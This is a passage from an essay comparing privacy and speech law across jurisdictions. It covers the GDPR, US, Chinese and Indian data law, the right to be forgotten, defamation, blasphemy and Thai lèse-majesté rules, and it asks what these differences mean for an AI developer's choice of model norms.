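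Goderis and Versteeg checked every constitution since the Second World War for 108 rights, then used a statistical model to test whether a country is more likely to adopt a right after countries linked to it have done so. Countries tended to follow their former colonizer and countries with the same legal tradition, religion, former colonizer or main aid donor. The pattern was strongest when a country wrote its first constitution.

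These links show how rights spread between countries more clearly than they show why. Two countries with the same aid donor might adopt the same right because the donor insisted, because its advisers were persuasive, or because both countries faced similar problems. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, reviewed studies of this sort and found that many have serious weaknesses in how they try to establish causes. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that each country worked out its list of rights alone, and that affects how much their agreement can prove.

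### The Brussels effect

Competition can also spread rules without any government deciding to copy them. One example is the *Brussels effect*, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in a 2012 article and explored further in a 2020 book. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet its rules there. If making a separate version for other markets costs too much, the company follows EU rules everywhere, so people in Brazil or Kenya get a product that meets European standards although their own law hasn't changed. The company then has a reason to ask its home government for the same rules, so that local rivals bear the same costs. Governments may also copy EU law for their own reasons, as many have with data protection.

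Bradford sets five conditions for companies to extend a jurisdiction's rules worldwide:

- The market is so large that companies would rather meet its rules than leave.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce them.
- The jurisdiction prefers strict rules, so that a company which meets them will usually satisfy laxer countries too.
- The rules cover something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas an investor can shift money to another country.
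- The company can't easily split its product or conduct between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

AI models meet the last condition only in part. If a company must change a model's shared weights to comply with a rule, the effects are hard to confine to one territory, but if a filter or a geoblock is enough, the rule needn't affect anyone elsewhere.

The conditions also explain why strict rules don't always spread. A model that refused to mock any king would comply with both Thai and American law. But Thailand's stricter rule doesn't set the standard elsewhere, because Thailand is a small part of the world market and a company can refuse the flyer there while writing it for everyone else. The European Union has a much better chance of spreading its rules, largely because it has more customers. The number of customers isn't evidence that the rules are right.

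## Do privacy laws agree?

Privacy law is some of the best evidence that legal systems converge. In 1973 Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law, a statute on what organizations may do with information about identifiable people. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* by the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf. An average of 3.3 countries a year enacted their first such law over the whole period, and 5.4 a year after 2020. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* reports that revisions of existing laws had become more important than first laws in new countries.

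The number of jurisdictions with privacy laws depends on what counts as one. Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, found data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80 per cent of the world's people. The 80 per cent excludes Americans protected only by state laws or by federal laws on particular industries. Swift (2023) reported in *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* that Greenleaf's 2023 survey did not list the United States among the countries without a privacy law. The United States has had a Privacy Act since 1974, but it covers only federal agencies' records.

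Most of the statutes share core principles. An organization must have a definite purpose for collecting personal data and should collect only what that purpose requires. It must keep the data accurate and secure, and let people see what it holds about them. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* lists several of these principles among the ideas other countries took from the GDPR, which has applied in the European Union since 2018.

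The principles are older. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU and with more members, put them into a treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. According to MercoPress's (2012) summary, the treaty requires organizations to store data for specified and legitimate purposes and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. An additional protocol requires each country that signs it to set up an independent authority. Countries outside Europe can join, and some have, including Argentina, Mexico and Senegal, but the United States, China and India have not.

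Convention 108+, the modernized version of Convention 108, dates from 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to take effect. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Far more governments have passed their own privacy laws than have accepted a binding international commitment about what those laws contain.

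Many of those statutes also have a common source, the GDPR. Greenleaf told Swift that it is usually the most important influence on a new law, although "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal". The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, which gives other governments a commercial reason to copy its rules. CEPA, a think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, believes countries adopted European-style rules partly for this reason and partly because they share Europe's concerns. The 172 statutes therefore reflect far fewer than 172 independent judgments about privacy.

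A country can still come to treat a borrowed law as its own. In 2026 Argentina's Supreme Court treated consent to the use of personal data as a requirement of the country's own constitution. The court could have relied on Convention 108, but it used national law, which European law had influenced, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Each country and region takes its own path*.

### The same duties in four systems

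The shared principles allow quite different rules. *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (Sharma, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compares six laws that apply to about 38 per cent of the world's population. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must get it before using the data, while California mostly lets a business use the data until the customer objects. A website that sells its visitors' browsing histories could therefore comply with Californian law but break European law.

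Schwartz and Peifer (2017), in *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*, trace the differences between European and American privacy law to different ideas of the person being protected. European law treats that person as someone with a fundamental right over personal data, while American law treats them as a consumer who trades data in a market and needs protection against unfair deals.

The United States still has no general federal privacy law for businesses. Congress has passed separate laws for medical records, credit reports, children's data and some other subjects, and the states have filled part of the gap. In March 2026, the law firm O'Melveny counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws in its *2026 Data Security and Privacy Compliance Checklist*. By July there were 24, including four whose laws don't take effect until 2027 or 2028, according to a software vendor's list, *International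 & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*.

China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, and India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The four systems differ most in how they treat the government.

| | Position of the state | Who enforces the law |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The GDPR does not reach national security, and the police have a separate law | An independent authority in each member state |
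| United States | State privacy laws mostly cover businesses; the Privacy Act covers federal agencies, with exemptions for police and intelligence work | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, plus a privacy agency in California |
| China | The law covers state bodies, but they need not notify people if this would get in the way of their duties | Chiefly the Cyberspace Administration, the government's internet regulator |
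| India | The central government can exempt any state body on grounds such as security or public order | A board whose members the central government appoints |

All four let the state do things with data that companies can't. A researcher could count these exemptions as another point of convergence, but it matters a great deal whether anyone can challenge what the state does under them. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down an EU law that made phone companies store records of everyone's calls. Chinese courts have no power to strike down a statute. Yet China's law looks close to Europe's on paper, and its clause on sending data abroad is very similar to the EU's adequacy rule, according to *The European model* by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

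India falls somewhere in between. A retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy, challenged the government's biometric identity system, and the government replied that the constitution contained no right to privacy. In 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously held that the constitution does protect privacy. Under the lead opinion, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law permits it, the aim is legitimate, and the means are proportionate to that aim. Six years later parliament gave the government its broad power to exempt state bodies. Critics doubt that such an open-ended power could pass the court's test.

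Independent regulators don't guarantee uniform practice either. Privacy Laws & Business describes research from the University of Warsaw that sorts the EU's national authorities by how actively they enforce the law on AI and automated decisions. The categories run from "very active" to "inert enforcers", although all the authorities apply the same GDPR.

### Dignity and liberty

These differences may be more than gaps in a common project that weaker systems will eventually fill. In a well-known article, *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, the Yale legal historian Whitman (2004) argues that Europeans and Americans value privacy for different reasons. In France and Germany, privacy protects a person's dignity, especially control over how they appear to others. The main threats are newspapers, merchants and anyone else who might expose a person to humiliation. In the United States, privacy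 protects liberty against the state, above all inside the home. A post published by CDT, an American digital rights group, summarizes the contrast as an American demand to be left alone and a European demand for respect.

Whitman's evidence comes from practices that Europeans and Americans find shocking in each other's countries. Europeans grow angry when they learn that American shops can see the credit history of customers who have never missed a payment. Americans can't believe that European governments may reject the name parents choose for a baby. They would also be surprised by a study Whitman cites, which found that French and German authorities tapped telephones at ten to thirty times the American rate. Whitman traces the European view to legal protections for aristocrats' honour, which France and Germany gradually extended to everyone.

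Whitman uses the contrast to criticize a common argument for privacy, in which writers describe an invasion of privacy and trust readers to feel how wrong it is. This works only if everyone has the same feelings. A developer would make the same mistake if its staff relied on their own sense of what should stay private.

One objection is that Whitman covers only a small part of the world. Basu, a specialist in internet law, argues that every culture has some form of privacy and that the European definition captures only some of the interests at stake. Dignity and liberty are also hard to separate. India's judges based the right to privacy on both, and American states have long let people sue over the publication of embarrassing private facts.

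California's history also casts doubt on whether culture explains the difference. In 1931 a Californian court let a former prostitute, whom a jury had acquitted of murder years before, sue the makers of a film that told her story under her real name. In 1971 the state's highest court allowed a similar claim by a man who had hijacked a truck in 1956 and had since led a respectable life. Both decisions would fit German law. The same court abandoned this approach in 2004 because the US Supreme Court had meanwhile given the press much stronger protection. Californians had not obviously changed their minds about whether former offenders deserve a fresh start.

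A defender of Whitman could reply that the Supreme Court's decisions are products of American culture, and that the thesis was only about tendencies. Later events fit the thesis reasonably well. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, while in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception of communications if it comes with safeguards. The thesis seems more useful for predicting where Europe and America will disagree than as evidence that either has a fixed set of values.

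### Should old information stay easy to find?

One of these disagreements concerns true information that a person would like others to forget. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name still led to 1998 newspaper notices of an auction of his property to recover social security debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that people can make a search engine remove such links from the results for their name if the information is no longer adequate or relevant. The newspaper could leave its pages online. The court was concerned that searching for a name lets anyone assemble a profile of that person. It held that the person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but may not if the person has a role in public life. The GDPR now includes a right to erasure, with an exception for free expression.

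The French authority then ordered Google to remove links from its sites worldwide, and fined it €100,000 for refusing. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice mostly sided with Google. EU law requires search engines to remove links only from their versions for EU countries, and to at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links another way. National authorities may still order worldwide removal under their own law. The court had itself created the right to have links removed, but it observed that many other countries have no such right, and that the balance between privacy and access to information probably varies a great deal around the world.

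American law starts from the opposite presumption. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter had broadcast the name of a young woman who died after a rape. The reporter had found her name in court papers, but Georgia law made broadcasting it a crime. The US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the accurate reporting of facts from open court records. In later cases it gave strong but not absolute protection to other true information that a publisher obtains lawfully.

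Courts in the United States and Europe have reached different results in disputes over newspaper archives. Police in Connecticut arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges in 2010, and prosecutors later dropped the case. State law then treated her as never having been arrested. She sued local newspapers that kept their reports of the arrest online, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against her because the arrest had still happened. In Belgium, a driver who had caused a fatal accident in 1994 asked the newspaper *Le Soir* to remove his name from its online archive. Belgian courts ordered it to do so, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the order did not violate the newspaper's freedom of expression.

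International law doesn't clearly favour either the European or the American approach to privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States and all EU members have ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. In *Tale of Two Privacy Laws*, Krishnamurthy finds that the GDPR is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect this right, and that the American method of regulating one industry at a time can be equally valid. If this is right, a developer can't justify choosing the European approach by citing the treaty alone.

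### The neighbour's conviction

Suppose a user gives a neighbour's full name and asks a model with a search tool, "Has my neighbour ever been convicted of a crime?" The model finds a local newspaper story from 2011 reporting that a court had fined the neighbour for stealing from a shop. The neighbour has never held any public position.

In France, the neighbour's criminal record is not open to the public. The GDPR allows organizations to handle data about convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. The newspaper could publish its story because the law makes exceptions for journalism. The GDPR also exempts personal and household activities, which covers the user's private curiosity but not the company that runs the model. The reasoning in *Google Spain* seems to apply more strongly to a model than to a search engine, since the model reads the pages and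 writes the profile itself.

Some answers would still be legal. A search engine usually removes a link only after someone asks, so the story may still be easy to find. If the neighbour were a mayor convicted of taking bribes, the public's interest in knowing would probably outweigh the mayor's privacy. If the conviction were for shoplifting fifteen years ago, a cautious company would have its model decline to report it.

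Privacy rules can differ even within the EU, because the GDPR leaves each member state to reconcile data protection with free expression. Sweden treats criminal judgments as public documents, and for years companies there sold online searches of them under the constitutional protection for publishers. In 2025, Sweden's Supreme Court began to restrict the bulk supply of judgments to these services.

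In Ohio, the user could probably look the neighbour up on the county court's website. *Cox* protects anyone who accurately repeats what the record contains, and state privacy laws generally exclude information from public records. Federal law regulates companies that sell background reports to employers and landlords, so the user's purpose can matter. Some states seal certain old convictions, but as Lorraine Martin found, this doesn't require others to delete what they have already published. American law therefore allows a model to tell the user about the fine but doesn't require it to, so the developer still has to decide whether it should.

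Japan is harder to classify. Its data protection statute generally requires companies to get consent before obtaining a person's criminal record, but makes an exception for facts that the press has already published. The courts weigh each case individually. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld damages for a man after a non-fiction book used his real name and revealed his conviction twelve years after his trial. In 2017 it refused to make Google remove reports of a man's arrest for paying a minor for sex, because his interest in privacy did not clearly outweigh the reasons for showing them. In 2022 it ordered Twitter to delete posts about a man's arrest ten years earlier for trespassing. By this reasoning, the neighbour's fine for shoplifting would probably stay private, while a recent and serious crime might not.

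If the neighbour has no conviction and the model invents one, the neighbour has grounds for complaint in all three jurisdictions, under the GDPR's duty of accuracy or the law of defamation. Privacy laws have largely converged on data holders' duties, such as keeping data accurate and secure and using it for a definite purpose. A developer could reasonably adopt these duties everywhere, but most of them concern how a company manages its records, and only a few, like accuracy, govern what a model says.

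The laws do not agree on when publishing a true fact outweighs a person's privacy, and the answer to the user's question depends on that. If a developer trained its model to refuse such questions in every country, people in Ohio would have to look up for themselves what their county already puts online. Training the model to answer everywhere would expose the French shoplifter in the way that French law tries to prevent.

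## Do laws on speech agree?

By 2006 nearly every constitution promised freedom of expression, and more than 170 states have joined the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Yet a cartoonist in Thailand could go to prison for the kind of cartoon of the king that a British newspaper would print. The treaty allows much of this difference because it lists grounds on which governments may restrict speech.

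### What the treaty allows

Article 19 of the ICCPR gives everyone an absolute right to hold opinions and a limited right to express them. States can restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests, which the UN Human Rights Committee explains in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The committee's eighteen independent experts monitor the treaty, and their comments carry a lot of weight but don't bind states.

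First, the restriction must be "provided by law", and the law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. Second, it must protect something on a fixed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, so a government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work and show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat. Suppose a city bans all leaflets to prevent litter. The ban is clear, and tidy streets might count as public order, but the city could instead fine people who drop leaflets, so the ban fails the third test.

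Article 20 requires states to ban both propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, even these bans must pass the tests in Article 19.

A state can join a treaty and decline part of it by entering a reservation. Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to ban war propaganda and the advocacy of hatred. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *List of ICCPR reservations* (2017) names 17 states with reservations or declarations on this article. Most were mainly concerned with war propaganda. Finland, for example, thought banning it might endanger free expression. Britain reserved the right not to pass any further laws on the subject. The American reservation, reproduced in *Reservations and Declarations*, is broader. It provides that Article 20 "does not authorize or require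 legislation or other action" restricting speech that the US Constitution protects, so the United States joined the treaty without agreeing to ban any more advocacy of hatred than it already did.

A country's reservations are a poor guide to how freely its people can speak. Ten states entered one on Article 19, and most of them are European democracies. Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted to keep licensing broadcasters. Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king, yet it entered no reservation on Article 19, and on Article 20 it only explained what it understood by "war".

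Judges also have wide discretion in interpreting terms such as "morals" and "necessary". *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) is the best-known example. Richard Handyside published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with frank advice on sex. Police seized the copies, and a court fined him and ordered their destruction, although the book circulated freely in several other European countries.

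Handyside complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a European treaty with a similar list of permitted restrictions. The court said that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but it ruled against him. It found no uniform European conception of morals, and thought British authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what British children should read. It therefore left them a *margin of appreciation*, meaning some latitude in how a state applies a shared right. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects this approach for Article 19 and decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary. The two bodies could therefore reach different decisions about the same book under very similar treaties.

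### Five kinds of speech

Counts of speech laws, like counts of privacy laws, vary with the definition. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* counted 79 countries and territories with such laws, out of 198. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) counted at least 89 countries, home to 57 per cent of the world's people. The second count included laws against "hurting religious sentiments", so the difference doesn't show that ten countries adopted blasphemy laws between the two counts.

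Every country has some law against defamation, or damage to a person's reputation, according to *Defamation ABC*, a guide by the free speech organization ARTICLE 19. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count cited in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Roughly twenty countries, nearly all in Europe, have a specific law against denying the Holocaust. It is harder to count the countries that punish hate speech or insults to rulers, because many do so under general laws on public order or sedition.

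Autocracies account for only part of the disagreement. Germany and the United States are both democracies and parties to the ICCPR, but Germany makes all five kinds of speech a crime in at least some circumstances, while the United States allows most of them.

| | Germany | United States | UN Human Rights Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring up hatred against an ethnic or religious group | Up to five years in prison | Legal, short of threats or incitement to imminent crime | States must ban it if it incites discrimination, hostility or violence |
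| Holocaust denial | Up to five years | Legal | States may not ban mistaken views of history in general |
| Blasphemy | Up to three years, if it could disturb the public peace | Legal | States may ban it only where it amounts to incitement under Article 20 |
| Insulting the head of state | Up to five years | Legal | An insult alone does not justify a penalty |
| Defamation | A crime, and grounds for a lawsuit | Mostly just grounds for a lawsuit | Criminal law only in the most serious cases, and never prison |

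The American rule on hateful speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, let a television crew film a rally where armed men burned a cross and made abusive remarks about Black people and Jews. He warned that the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Court ruled that a state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if they mean to bring about "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed. A German court could punish the abusive remarks themselves, even if nobody was about to act on them.

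European law on genocide denial is less uniform than the German rule suggests. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint by Roger Garaudy, whom French courts had convicted over a book that denied the Holocaust. It held that such denial abuses the freedoms in the European treaty, so they don't protect it. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) the court considered a Turkish politician whom Swiss courts had convicted for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". It ruled by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The majority reasoned that Switzerland had no particular connection with the killings of 1915, whereas countries that had lived through Nazi rule had special reasons to punish Holocaust denial. A developer therefore wouldn't find a general rule about denying genocide even within Europe, because the law depends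 on which genocide is denied and in which country.

The UN Human Rights Committee's position has also shifted, or at least become harder to state. In 1996 it upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who had denied in an interview that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews. The committee thought the restriction helped Jews in France live free from fear of antisemitism. In 2011 it rejected general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. One can reconcile the two positions by allowing a state to punish denial only when it stirs up hatred, but the French law had no such condition.

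The European court has been more willing than the committee to accept restrictions on blasphemy. In 2018 it upheld a €480 fine that Austria had imposed on a woman who suggested in a seminar that the prophet Muhammad was a paedophile. The committee's position is that states can't use blasphemy laws to punish commentary on religious doctrine. England abolished blasphemy as a crime in 2008, while in Pakistan it can carry the death penalty. A researcher who counted Austria and Pakistan as having the same norm would miss the difference between a fine and a possible death sentence.

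Defamation laws share a purpose but differ on who has to prove what. Suppose a user asks a model for a post accusing the local mayor of taking bribes, and the accusation later turns out to be false. In the United States, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the mayor can win damages only by proving that the user knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it. In England, the user would generally have to prove that the accusation was true, or that publishing it was in the public interest and they reasonably believed so. A model that followed English law would need much better evidence before writing the post than one that followed US law.

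### One website and two courts

Judges in France and the United States faced this kind of disagreement over a single website. In 2000, LICRA, a French league against racism, and a union of Jewish students sued the American company Yahoo in Paris. Yahoo's auction site offered Nazi flags, uniforms and other objects, and people in France could view them, although French law forbids displaying Nazi insignia. Yahoo replied that it ran the site from the United States for Americans and couldn't reliably tell where its visitors were.

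The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, noticed that Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. Three experts he consulted estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90 per cent if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Gomez ordered Yahoo to keep users in France away from the auctions or pay 100,000 francs a day.

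Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable. In 2001 Judge Jeremy Fogel agreed. He held that France could regulate speech within its own borders, but that an American court couldn't enforce an order that would violate the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech. In 2006 an appeals court threw out Yahoo's case without settling the speech question, because the judges couldn't agree on whether they should hear the case.

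A good enough geoblock would have satisfied both rulings, since Gomez wanted Yahoo to block users in France and Fogel wanted to protect speech in the United States. But Yahoo had meanwhile banned most Nazi memorabilia from its auctions worldwide. Although Yahoo denied that the French order was the reason, Americans could no longer use the site for sales that their constitution protected.

An AI developer could produce the same result by accident if it trained the French rule into a model's shared weights. A filter for users in France would be closer to what Gomez ordered, though the experts' estimates suggest it would miss some of them, since people can still disguise where they are.

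### What nearly every country forbids

Some speech is a crime almost everywhere. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. More than 170 states, including the United States, have joined a UN protocol from 2000 that requires them to outlaw producing and distributing such images. This agreement is much stronger than agreement on a phrase such as "freedom of expression", because the protocol describes what the images show, governments of very different kinds prosecute people for making them, and human rights bodies support the ban.

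Even so, the definitions differ in borderline cases. The protocol covers "any representation" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that used no real child, although prosecutors can still charge people over some such images under obscenity law. Britain bans possession of certain sexual drawings of children. Japan outlawed possession of photographs and films only in 2014, and the ban excludes manga and animation. Countries also differ on whether two seventeen-year-olds commit a crime by exchanging sexual pictures of themselves.

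A developer could adopt the strictest rule and refuse all sexual images of children, whether real, generated or drawn. No country's law would require it to produce them. A strict rule does little harm here because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for such images, though the developer would still have to let the model discuss abuse with victims, doctors and police. That reasoning doesn't apply to political speech, where the strictest rule in the world would stop people from criticizing their rulers.

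Direct incitement to violence is the other obvious candidate for agreement. If a man outside a shop tells an angry crowd to burn it down now, with the owner inside, he would probably be breaking the law in any country. Laws agree less when the violence is more distant or the encouragement less direct. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the US Supreme Court protected a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he wasn't calling for anything immediate. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 can apply to a statement that glorifies past attacks in a way that invites people to copy them. The UN Human Rights Committee warns that offences such as "praising" or "glorifying" terrorism need clear definitions, or they will restrict too much speech.

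These differences would affect what a model does. Under the shared rule, it should refuse to write the speech that incites the crowd to attack the shop, whichever country the user is in. But the rule doesn't cover a poem praising a long-dead rebel who bombed a barracks, which might be lawful in Ohio, risky in London and a serious crime in a country whose government still regards the rebel's cause as a threat.

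### When the count and human rights law disagree

UNESCO's figure is a more serious problem for the argument from legal agreement. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, more than four-fifths of UNESCO's members. If wide agreement among legal systems is a reason to train a model to follow a norm, there is a good case for training it to treat damage to someone's reputation as a matter for the criminal courts. Such a model would be very careful about ridiculing or accusing anyone, including politicians.

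By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee asks states to consider abolishing criminal defamation and says prison is never an appropriate penalty for it. The Committee says public figures, including heads of state, are "legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition". It also criticizes laws on *lèse-majesté*, the crime of insulting a monarch, and objects to heavier penalties based on who the target was.

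Some of the 160 countries may still comply with the treaty, because the committee accepts criminal law for the most serious cases. A statute that allows truth as a defence and imposes only fines might be acceptable. UNESCO's number also covers laws that protect private people, such as a teacher whom a parent falsely accuses of theft. But threatening people with prison for defamation is common, and it fails the committee's standard no matter how many countries do it.

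The developer needs a reason beyond the number of countries on each side to decide whether treaties or statutes better represent what states agree on. More states have joined the ICCPR than have criminal defamation laws, so a supporter of legal agreement could argue that the human rights position may have wider support. But those states accepted a general right with an exception for "reputations", and the committee published its detailed interpretation decades later. Many governments joined the treaty and kept their criminal laws, which suggests that they either read it differently or didn't intend to comply with it.

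Another reply is that laws nobody enforces shouldn't count. The Oversight Board used a version of this rule to choose countries for its test of AI models. It classed countries as permissive if they had no law penalizing criticism of authority, or had one with little or no evidence of enforcement. This group included Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The restrictive group included Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities actively enforce such laws.

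The rule sensibly does not count Britain among the countries that punish people for advocating a republic. The Treason Felony Act 1848 appears to make calling in print for the removal of the monarch punishable by life in prison. The editor of *The Guardian* asked the courts to confirm that republican articles were legal, but in 2003 Britain's highest court declined to rule, largely because nobody was going to prosecute him.

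But a law can come back into use. Thai prosecutors largely stopped bringing new lèse-majesté cases in 2018 and charged some critics with sedition or computer crimes instead. In June 2020 the prime minister said that the king didn't want the law used. A researcher who left out unenforced laws that summer might have removed Thailand from the list. In November, after large protests calling for reform of the monarchy, the government started using the law again, and it has since charged more than 270 people. A lack of prosecutions can also mean that the law has frightened people out of mocking the ruler.

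Enforcement is also hard to measure. The Oversight Board used ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, as a proxy. This was reasonable for a study of how models treat different countries, but it would be circular in a count meant to find which speech norms the world shares. If researchers remove countries with low scores for free expression, the rest will naturally support it.

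If criminal laws count only where officials enforce them, a fair count should also include constitutional promises of free speech only where governments keep them. That would remove many of the promises along with the unenforced criminal laws, and might leave one group of countries that protect political criticism and another that punish it.

The rule also would not remove every criminal law on insult from the democracies. Japan raised the maximum penalty for insult to a year in prison in 2022, after a television performer who had received a lot of online abuse killed herself. In 2024, German police searched a pensioner's home while investigating him for reposting an image that called the economy minister an idiot. Germany may be wrong about this, as the committee's comment suggests, but it does enforce its law.

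### The flyer in three countries

The request "Write a flyer mocking the king" raises all of these problems. The user might want a drawing of the king asleep on a heap of banknotes, captioned "Your taxes at work". This flyer would contain no threat and no factual claim precise enough for a court to check.

In Thailand, section 112 of the criminal code punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. Anyone can file a complaint, and truth is no defence. Each offence carries three to fifteen years in prison, and courts add the sentences together. In January 2024 an appeals court gave Mongkol Thirakhot, an online clothes seller, a total of fifty years for posts on Facebook. A person who handed out the flyer in Bangkok would risk a long prison sentence.

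Thailand's government argues that section 112 protects the king's reputation much as libel law protects everyone else's, and that the monarchy is a matter of national security. Article 19 allows both aims. The law does worse on the other two tests. Its wording is so vague that in 2015 the authorities charged a factory worker over sarcastic posts about the king's dog. Ordinary defamation in print carries at most two years in prison in Thailand, so the victim's identity can add thirteen years to the sentence. The flyer doesn't endanger anyone, and prison hardly seems the least intrusive way to protect the king's reputation.

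Many Thais revere the monarchy, perhaps more deeply than outsiders realize, but that doesn't show that they accept this law. The party that won the most seats in the 2023 election had campaigned to amend section 112. The Constitutional Court treated the campaign as an attempt to overthrow the system of government and dissolved the party the following year. A law's survival is weak evidence of public support when a court punishes people for trying to change it through an election.

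In the United Kingdom, the same flyer about King Charles would be legal. It could break the law if it were threatening or abusive and the user displayed it where someone was likely to feel harassed, but a flyer about a sleeping king is not threatening or abusive. The police have sometimes been stricter than the law. On the morning of the coronation in 2023, they arrested the leader of the campaign group Republic and several colleagues who were preparing a protest, then released them without charge and later expressed regret.

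The United States Constitution protects mockery of foreign kings as well as of the country's own president. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody in which a well-known preacher describes drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. A drawing of a king on a pile of money is much milder. The user would lose protection only by adding something like a serious threat.

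Thai law can also punish people for what they say abroad, since section 112 applies to acts outside the country. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, posted translated extracts from a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado. Police arrested him when he visited Thailand in 2011, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He received a royal pardon in 2012. A model that writes the flyer for a Thai student in Boston might therefore do well to mention the danger of travelling home, so that the student can decide whether the joke is worth the risk.

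Human rights law gives a developer good grounds for not following section 112 everywhere, but it doesn't strictly require a company to write the flyer, because it mainly binds states. The Oversight Board relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them. Under these principles, the model should write the flyer for users in London and Boston, whichever king they choose. Some models already refuse when the king is Thailand's.

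The Bangkok case is harder because a company with staff there may have to choose between refusing the flyer and exposing its staff to prosecution. The same principles would favour the narrowest restriction that keeps the staff safe. That might mean declining the request only for users in Thailand and telling them that Thai law is the reason.

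## Does agreement on human dignity settle any cases?

A developer who finds that countries disagree about privacy and speech might look for a deeper value behind both, and human dignity is the obvious candidate. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all people are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". McCrudden (2008) notes in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* that the word appears in four other places in the Declaration. The ICCPR and its companion treaty on economic and social rights both state that human rights derive from the dignity of the person.

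Most national constitutions use the word too. The Constitutional Design Group's *Human Dignity* (2011) found it in about 70 per cent of those in force in 2000. Daly and May's *Mapping Dignity Law* (2020) reports that more than 160 constitutions recognized legal rights to dignity by 2020. These figures aren't reliable evidence of growth, because the first includes any explicit mention of dignity, even one in a preamble, rather than only legal rights to it.

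The constitutions don't all use the word "dignity" for the same purpose. Germany's makes dignity inviolable, while Iran's pairs it with "freedom coupled with responsibility before God". Lebanon's 1926 constitution used dignity to require respect for religions, according to the legal scholar Andrea Pin. The Lebanese diplomat Charles Malik later did much to make the word prominent in the Universal Declaration. The Declaration's drafters could all accept the word partly because each could interpret it differently.

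### What judges agree on

McCrudden compared how courts in many countries use dignity and found that judges share a "minimum core" of three claims. The first is that every human being has worth just by being human. The second is that other people must respect that worth, which rules out some ways of treating a person. The third is that the state exists for the sake of individuals, not the other way round.

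Judges draw very different conclusions from these claims. Germany's Constitutional Court held that a foetus has dignity, which the state must protect. *2020-2026 Supplement* (Daly and May, 2026) reports that Mexico's Supreme Court used dignity in 2023 to reject penalties for abortion in the first twelve weeks. The court reasoned that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy takes away her control over her own life. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a ban on hate propaganda partly because such propaganda attacks people's dignity. McCrudden thinks this argument would fail in the US Supreme Court.

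Courts also disagree about how much weight to give dignity. In Germany no other interest can outweigh it, whereas Israeli courts balance it against other rights. Two judges could therefore agree that a law harms someone's dignity and still disagree about whether to strike it down.
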